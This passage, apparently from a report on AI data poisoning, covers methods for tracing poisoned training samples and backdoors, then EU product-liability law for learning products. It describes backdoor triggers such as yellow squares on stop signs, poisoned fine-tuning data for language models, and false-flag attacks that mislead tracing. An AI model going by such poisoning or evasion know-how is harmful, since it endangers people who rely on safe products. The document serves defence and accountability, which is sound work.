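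The calculation also takes a lot of computing power. H has a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters, though there are ways to avoid computing them all. When Shan and colleagues used influence functions to trace the yellow-square attack, precision and recall were below 69%. On a much larger image collection, the calculation hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

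A more basic difficulty is that poisoned samples work as a group. If the manufacturer removes one of 200 images with squares, the other 199 still teach the model the same thing, so each image seems unimportant. Adding up the individual estimates may not solve this, because the sum can poorly approximate the whole group's effect, as Basu, You and Feizi (2019) note in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*. They propose a correction that made the approximation more accurate for linear models.

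Gradient tracing is cheaper because it leaves out H. If the developer saved the model's parameters θₜ at several points during training, when the learning rate was ηₜ, the score for sample z is

Σₜ ηₜ × ∇L(test, θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ).

A high score means that training on z also pushed the model towards the wrong answer in the test example. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) used a simplified version that compressed the gradients and calculated them only for the last four blocks of the network. This version processed 939,343 training examples in about an hour on eight graphics processors.

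Reddy and colleagues tested the method on language models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code. They compared the gradients of the models' harmful answers with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time for one model and 60.4% for another. Guessing would give 50%. Scores like these can help a team decide what to inspect first, but they are too weak to justify accusing anyone.

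The scores can also depend on chance. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, found that swapping the order of two images in a digit classifier's training data greatly changed the influence of one of them. Their method uses the full range of scores during training instead of the average. They tested it on a language model trained on 50 instructions that portrayed Joe Biden negatively, mixed with clean ones. The top-ranked fifth of the data contained over 60% of the poisoned instructions, compared with 44% for an earlier method. An investigator who read that fifth could still miss more than a third of the poisoned instructions.

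Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that investigators should ask how a sample changes the range of models training might produce, since the same data can yield different models. This seems right for poisoning, but estimating that range directly requires training many models.

A high score doesn't prove that a sample contains the problem. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small language models with and without examples of particular facts or grammatical constructions, then checked whether three scoring methods found those examples. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average but didn't always contain the fact or construction.

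Better methods may overcome some of these problems. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested several on 5,000 instructions, 5% of which contained a backdoor trigger. Methods based on parameter gradients did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were very similar, but a method using the model's internal representations reached nearly 100% precision.

### Halving the archive

If the manufacturer has kept all its data, it can retrain the model to find out when the poison entered. Suppose its archive holds 64 weekly intakes, and all the images with squares arrived in week 43. The investigator trains a new model without half of the suspect weeks and tests it on stop signs with squares. If the new model still misreads them, the poisoned week must be among the suspect weeks that remained in the training data.

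| Run | Weeks left out | Does the model still misread marked stop signs? | Weeks still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–32 | Yes | 33–64 |
| 2 | 33–48 | No | 33–48 |
| 3 | 33–40 | Yes | 41–48 |
| 4 | 41–44 | No | 41–44 |
| 5 | 41–42 | Yes | 43–44 |
| 6 | 43 | No | 43 |

Six runs are enough because halving 64 weeks six times leaves one. The investigator can then search within that week in the same way, by town or by intake channel. If the manufacturer fine-tunes its model every week and has saved each version, it can instead test the saved versions to find the first that misreads marked signs. This also takes six tests but no retraining, provided the backdoor doesn't fade in later versions.

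The method needs a reliable test for the fault, so it works only once someone knows the trigger or has a recording of the failure. For a very large model, six training runs may also take too much compute. It takes less compute to list suspect data using gradients or Shan and colleagues' method, then retrain once without it to check that the fault disappears.

Halving can lead to the wrong week if the poison arrived over several weeks. Suppose 20 images with squares arrived in each of weeks 28 to 37, and any 100 of them are enough to create the backdoor. Leaving out weeks 1–32 removes 100 images, but the other 100 still cause the fault, so the investigator concentrates on weeks 33–64. Leaving out only weeks 33–48 removes those other 100 but puts the first 100 back, so the fault remains. The investigator then searches weeks 49–64, which contain no poison, and eventually blames week 64.

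A seventh run without week 64 would reveal the mistake. The investigator could then start with the oldest data and find which added week causes the fault. That would be week 32, when the hundredth image arrived, although the first squares had arrived in week 28.

Some data is harmful only in combination. If clean images activate a dormant backdoor, as in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, removing either the poison or the clean images makes the fault disappear. Suppose the poison arrived in week 10 and the clean images in week 50. An investigator who starts by leaving out weeks 1–32 will trace the fault to the poison, but one who starts by leaving out weeks 33–64 will wrongly trace it to the clean images.

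The search can also fail by chance. Suppose training on the poisoned week produces the backdoor only 80% of the time. In the example, runs 1, 3 and 5 include that week, so the probability that all three show the backdoor is 0.8³, or about 51%. Repeating every run three times and counting the backdoor as present if it appears at least once raises this to about 98%, but requires 18 runs instead of six.

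Finally, the manufacturer may have deleted some recordings to protect people's privacy. If these included the images with squares, a model retrained on the remaining data won't have the backdoor that the cars on the road still have. The investigator will know that the missing data probably mattered but won't be able to examine it. A hash that survives the deletion can confirm that a file existed, but not whether it showed a yellow square. The manufacturer could keep a less personal record, such as the type of sign, its location and any unexplained markings.

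### Federated and online learning

In federated learning, the developer never has the training examples, so it can trace poisoning only to a device. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) save the shared model and the devices' updates from some training rounds. After a misclassification, they score each device with a formula like the one for gradient tracing, using the device's update in place of a sample's gradient.

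Relying on a high score alone could lead to blaming an honest device. For example, a car in a town full of speed-limit signs will push the model towards answering "speed limit". Jia and colleagues therefore calculate a second score using an input without the attacker's trigger. The honest car scores high on both inputs, while a malicious device scores high mainly on the one the model got wrong. They report accurate tracing in simulations with 100 devices, usually 20 of them malicious.

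The developer has to plan to store updates before an attack happens. If each update is 100 megabytes and 1,000 phones take part in each round, saving the updates from 100 rounds requires 10 terabytes. Storing updates also raises privacy concerns, which Jia and colleagues acknowledge. Even a correct result identifies only a device, whose owner may be another victim of the attacker.

Online learning is harder to investigate because the model can influence its own future training data. Suppose a fake click leads a recommender to show a video to more people, and some of them like it. If an investigator tries to measure the fake click's effect by deleting it from the log and replaying the rest, the replay will still include those likes, many of which would not have happened without the fake click.

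In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own actions. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) describes this circular dependency and finds that existing tracing methods don't account for it. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) proves that replaying the data can't, in general, recover a sample's true effect, but identifies a class of systems for which logged data is enough to do so.

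If an online learner discards its inputs, investigators may be unable to trace poisoned samples. Suppose the running-mean detector keeps only its current mean, which has moved by half the radius of its accepted region. With a window of 1,000 points, 500 hostile points could have caused this, but so could a legitimate change in the network's traffic. Saving the mean every hour would let investigators see when it moved, but not whether an attacker caused the shift. ByteDance's recommender is easier to investigate because it stores its training examples for later use.

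### What tracing says about fault or attack

The table shows how far each kind of evidence is likely to take an investigator.

| Question | Best evidence | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Which samples caused the fault? | Tracing methods, confirmed by retraining | Good for large groups, weak for a few images among millions |
| Which channel did they use? | Provenance records | Reliable if the source couldn't falsify them |
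| When did they enter? | Dated snapshots | An exact date |
| When did the attacker act? | Older recordings of the same place | A range of dates at best |
| Who did it? | Access logs, witnesses | Often an account or device, not a person |
| Was it deliberate? | The pattern of changes | Suggestive, rarely conclusive |

Investigators usually find it harder to date the act that poisoned a sample than to date the sample's intake. If one car recorded a sign without a square on March 3 and another recorded it with a square on March 9, someone added the square between those dates. But cars upload only a small share of what their cameras capture, so the manufacturer may have no earlier recording of that sign.

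Intent is even harder to determine because it can't be read from the model, but the pattern of changes may offer clues. Squares on every speed-limit sign in a town, but on nothing else, look more deliberate than squares scattered around one shop. In the X-ray example, a log showing that one account changed 60 diagnoses in a night would be strong evidence of tampering, though not of who was using the account.

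An attacker might also plant misleading evidence. Shan and colleagues warn of "false flag" attacks, in which someone designs a misclassification so that the tracing method implicates an innocent supplier. Gao and colleagues' method has the same weakness if users submit false reports. Both papers recommend human review.

Tracing is most useful for establishing whether the data was already bad at intake. If the squares were in the original recordings, the investigator should look for a cause on the road and ask why the manufacturer's checks missed them. If the recordings were sound and someone changed their labels in May, the fault arose in the manufacturer's development process, whether through malice or by mistake. Without a snapshot from April, the manufacturer may be unable to tell which happened or prove it to anyone else.

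## Who is liable when a product learns something harmful after sale

If the cyclist hit in January sues the carmaker, the court may not have to decide whether the data team was careless. The European Union has had liability without fault for products since 1985, so a manufacturer must pay for injuries that a defective product causes even if it was not negligent. The injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them.

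The 1985 rules gave manufacturers a defence against liability if the defect probably didn't exist when they put the product on the market. That is reasonable for a kettle, which the manufacturer can't alter after selling it, but it could also protect a manufacturer that later sends out a poisoned update. Suppose the carmaker sold the car in June 2027, the squares went up in March 2028, and the poisoned model reached the car in November 2028, two months before the crash. The carmaker could argue that the car was sound when sold. It could also question whether software was a product at all.

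The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces these rules for products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It largely removes the old defence for software that the manufacturer still controls. No court has applied it yet. Judges will be bound by its articles and can use its recitals, which are numbered explanations, to interpret them.

### Defects, learning and control

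Software is now a product, whether it runs in a car or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system is its manufacturer. Information is not a product, so a hospital's records probably aren't one either. They might still count as a "component" of the model trained on them, since a component can be any intangible item integrated into a product. The hospital would then be liable alongside the developer if the records were defective. But training data shapes a model's parameters and doesn't obviously become part of the model, and no court has decided whether it counts as a component.

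Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including any ability the product has to keep learning after sale and any cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets some of these requirements, and its reporting duties took effect on September 11, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026).

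The court also has to choose the date as of which it judges the product. This is normally the date the manufacturer puts it on the market, but if the manufacturer keeps control afterwards, it is the date that control ends. A manufacturer has control if it supplies or authorises updates or other modifications, or is merely able to supply updates. By this definition, a connected car could remain under its maker's control for most of its life. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government's bill to put the directive into national law, concludes that if the manufacturer still has control when the damage occurs, the court should judge the product as of that date. In the cyclist's case, the court would therefore judge the product as of January 2029 rather than June 2027.

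Article 11 keeps the old defence but adds exceptions. A manufacturer can't use the defence if the defect is due to software, including updates, or to a lack of updates needed for safety, and the cause was within the manufacturer's control. The recitals specifically mention machine-learning algorithms.

The directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. Someone made ill by a flattering chatbot could therefore have a claim, but a contractor that lost business when a poisoned spam filter hid its bid would not, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left, and *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026)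 reports that EU lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back.

### When a modified product counts as new

A substantially modified product counts as a new product. If product safety law has its own test for substantial modification, courts use that test. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. According to the recitals, an update or an AI system's continuous learning can substantially modify a product, which then counts as new from the time the modification is actually made. That time is hard to determine if a device drifts a little every day.

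As with planned changes under the EU AI Act, it is unclear whether to judge a modification by its aim or its result. The November update was meant to improve sign reading but created a new hazard. The German chamber of industry and commerce (DIHK) finds it hard to determine when a modification is substantial. In *Anlagenkonvolut zum Wortprotokoll der 31. Sitzung vom 13. April 2026* (Kulaga, Methmann and colleagues, 2026), a collection of statements for a parliamentary hearing, DIHK proposes a list of changes that would never count as substantial, including software updates that don't change a function. A carmaker could easily describe a poisoned update that way.

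If the new rules apply, the carmaker is liable for a defective update whether or not the update is a substantial modification. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product goes on the market, which for this car is June 2037, but a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. If a poisoned update arrived in November 2036 and caused a crash in January 2038, the victim could therefore claim only if the update was a substantial modification.

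The answer may matter even more for cars sold before the new rules, which will be most of the cars on the road for the next few years. The 1985 rules, including the old defence, still apply to a car sold in 2025, even if its maker sends it a poisoned update in 2028. A victim could argue that the update was a substantial modification that made the car a new product, or that the update is itself a software product placed on the market in 2028. Both arguments seem reasonable, but neither has been tested.

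### National laws

The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in force by December 9, 2026. Until a state passes its law, an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it where they can.

Many EU states will probably be late in transposing the new Product Liability Directive. By June 24, 2026, only Hungary had finished, according to a survey by the law firm Faegre Drinker, *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026). Thirteen others were at some stage of preparation, and the remaining 13, including France, Spain and Poland, had made no significant progress. The German parliament was due to vote on October 8 (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026) and passed the law that week (*Umfassende Modernisierung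 des Produkthaftungsrechts*, press release, 2026). As of December 4, Austria had only a draft, with no government bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

The starting date is slightly unclear. Article 2 covers products placed on the market "after" December 9, and Article 21 keeps the old rules for those placed "before" it, so neither covers products placed on the market that day. The German bill applies the new rules to those products.

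### Three cases

Suppose the new rules apply and someone is hurt in each of these cases.

| Case | Who counts as the manufacturer | When the defect arose | Can they argue that the defect arose after sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carmaker sends out a poisoned update | The carmaker, plus any supplier that made the model | In the model, at training; in a car already sold, when the update arrived | No |
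| A robot lawnmower learns from its owner's garden | The mower's maker | At sale if the design is at fault, otherwise during use | Not if the maker can send updates; otherwise perhaps |
| A hospital retrains an X-ray program on its own records | The hospital, if the change is substantial and the original maker didn't agree to it; otherwise only the original maker | When the hospital retrained the program | The hospital can't; the original maker can if it had no control |

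**The carmaker** is the clearest case. If a supplier trained the model, the cyclist can claim the full amount from either company, and the companies can settle their shares between themselves. Approval by a vehicle authority doesn't help the carmaker, which escapes liability only if complying with the law caused the defect, and no law required it to train on unchecked recordings.

Suppose the carmaker sends out a clean model in December and the car's owner doesn't install it. The carmaker probably remains liable to the injured cyclist. Under the recitals, a manufacturer isn't liable for a missing security update if it supplied one and the owner ignored it, but this defect came from the November update, which the carmaker did supply. A court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was at fault, for example by ignoring an update, but the cyclist had no update to install. The carmaker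 can send the clean model without admitting a defect, because under Article 7 a product isn't defective merely because a better version follows.

In Germany, the cyclist might never sue the carmaker. The German government expects motor insurers to keep paying for such accidents and then to seek the money from the manufacturer where appropriate. The dispute over the yellow squares could therefore be between the insurer and the carmaker, both of which have ample legal resources.

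Suppose a lawnmower keeps learning which objects it can safely drive over. A neighbour throws scraps of red paper over the fence every few days until the mower learns that red things are harmless, and it then injures a toddler wearing red shoes. The family's best argument is that the mower was defective from the start, because its maker set no limits to stop it learning something so dangerous. The recitals support this by stating that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm.

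The maker could reply that the design was sensible and the defect arose in the garden. This defence fails if the maker can send updates to the mower, because the software is still within its control. If the mower has no internet connection, the text can be read in two ways. Control could mean the ability to change the product, in which case the maker lost control at sale and can use this defence. Or the maker could have control because it supplied the learning software, which is how one recital describes control.

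The Bundesregierung lists damage from products that keep learning alongside damage from faulty updates, but bases liability for both on the manufacturer's continuing control. DIHK objects that covering updates and self-learning functions makes manufacturers permanently responsible for a product. Neither position settles the case of the offline mower. A reading that doesn't require continuing control seems better, because otherwise a manufacturer could reduce its liability by making a learning product impossible to repair.

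A hospital buys the X-ray program and retrains it on its own records, including 60 that an intruder has altered. Under Article 8, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it into service counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. A publicly funded hospital probably isn't exempt, because the recitals treat products made for publicly funded services as commercial. The hospital could escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the program it didn't change, but retraining may have changed every parameter.

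If the original maker invited customers to retrain the program and supplied the tools, it probably authorised the modification and remains liable. Merely making retraining technically possible may not be enough. Under the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to a third party's component just by allowing for one, and a court could apply the same reasoning to retraining.

Liability is less clear if the hospital retrained the program without permission but the original manufacturer could still send updates. Being able to send updates may be enough to meet the definition of control, which would make the original manufacturer liable for a change it never approved. Under the German bill, who becomes the new manufacturer depends on whether the original one agreed to the change, but the broader control test still determines whether the original one can use the old defence. Read literally, the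 bill could make both the hospital and the original manufacturer liable, though a court might well find that too harsh on the original manufacturer.

If the hospital's retraining wasn't substantial and the original maker had no control, the patient may have no claim against either under the directive. The patient would then have to rely on ordinary negligence law, which the directive leaves in place. Faegre Drinker considers it unsettled whether victims in Germany can still use fault-based liability alongside the new rules, but the German government says they can in the explanation of its bill.

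### The attacker's share of the blame

Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a third party also helped cause the damage. The recitals give the example of someone who exploits a security vulnerability. The carmaker therefore can't pay the cyclist only half and leave them to recover the rest from whoever put up the squares. That person may be unknown or have no money, and the rule puts this risk on the carmaker instead of the cyclist. The carmaker can still try to recover its costs from the attacker under national law.

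However, Article 13 applies only if the product was defective. If someone covers a stop sign with a sack, the car may still be as safe as anyone could expect, in which case the carmaker owes nothing. The dispute will therefore be about how much hostile interference people can expect a product to withstand. A small square on a stop sign wouldn't fool a human driver, so a court would probably expect a car that reads signs to cope with it. That expectation doesn't depend on whether engineers call the poisoning a development fault or an operational attack.

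### Missing records in court

The cyclist has no access to the carmaker's training data. Under Article 9, a court must order the carmaker to disclose relevant evidence if the cyclist presents enough facts to make the claim plausible. A recording of the car driving past a stop sign with a yellow square would help make it plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, which may include how the company screens its data.

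The carmaker may also have to compile new documents from evidence it already has, such as a list of all recordings that show a square. It is less clear whether a court could make it retrain a model without those recordings to see whether the fault disappears. The German government estimates that companies will spend about 40 minutes on each disclosure, which might be enough to find a drawing of a simple product such as a kettle but is probably too little to compile such a list or retrain a model.

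Article 10 then makes the case easier to prove. The court must presume that the product is defective if

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence it was ordered to disclose,
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.

Once a defect is established, the court must also presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. For example, injury to a cyclist in a collision is typical of a defect that makes a car drive past stop signs.

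If the case is so complex that the cyclist faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect or its effect even after disclosure, the cyclist need only show that the one in question is likely. Under the recitals, machine learning is an example of such complexity, and claimants needn't explain how an AI system works. Faegre Drinker reports that Sweden and Finland have dropped "excessive" from their drafts, which may make the claimant's task easier still. A manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

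A carmaker might think it safer to keep no records of its training data. Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a company that never saved a snapshot of that data arguably doesn't breach the article by failing to produce one. The recitals treat a missing log as grounds for presuming a defect, but only where the law requires the product to record its own operation.

But missing records would probably hurt the carmaker more than the cyclist. They make the defect harder to prove, which helps the cyclist qualify for the lower standard of proof. They also leave the carmaker with little evidence to rebut a presumption or support a defence, which the carmaker has to prove. In the hospital case, an original maker that can't show which model it delivered will struggle to prove that the defect arose later.

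DIHK warns that companies will need complete documentation from development onwards. It fears that a court will hold a failed test against a company that didn't record what it changed afterwards. This is a burden, but the data team needs much of this paperwork anyway to find the poisoned samples. DIHK goes too far when it says that a company that discloses too little loses the case. The court then presumes only that the product was defective, and the company can rebut that presumption.

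### Could anyone have discovered the poison?

A manufacturer also has a defence if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow the defect to be discovered. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, so it doesn't matter what the carmaker's own engineers knew.

A carmaker could argue that a backdoor is this kind of defect because ordinary tests miss it. The cyclist could reply that researchers have long known about data poisoning and that the squares were visible in the recordings.

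The outcome may depend on what "discovered" means. If it is enough that some known test would have revealed the defect, the defence almost always fails, because trying the trigger reveals any backdoor. If there must have been a known way to find the trigger without already knowing it, the defence could succeed when the poison is well hidden. For the yellow squares it should fail on either reading, since a person who reviewed unusual markings could have noticed them. It would be much stronger for the number lists that taught a language model to answer one user in German, because nobody reading them would have seen anything wrong. The directive doesn't specify whether the cost of looking matters, and no court has decided how the defence applies to a poisoned model.

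The Bundesregierung also expects a manufacturer to follow scientific progress and correct defects that become discoverable while it keeps control of the product. If, in early December 2028, someone published a reliable way to find such backdoors, the carmaker could no longer rely on what scientists knew when it released the model in November. The directive sets no deadline for applying the new method, so it doesn't settle whether the carmaker should have done so before a crash in January.

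The defence also varies between countries, because member states may exclude it for certain products or keep older laws that exclude it. According to Faegre Drinker, Finland doesn't plan to allow it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A carmaker that sent the same undetectable backdoor to all its cars in Europe could therefore be liable for a crash in Finland but not in Germany.
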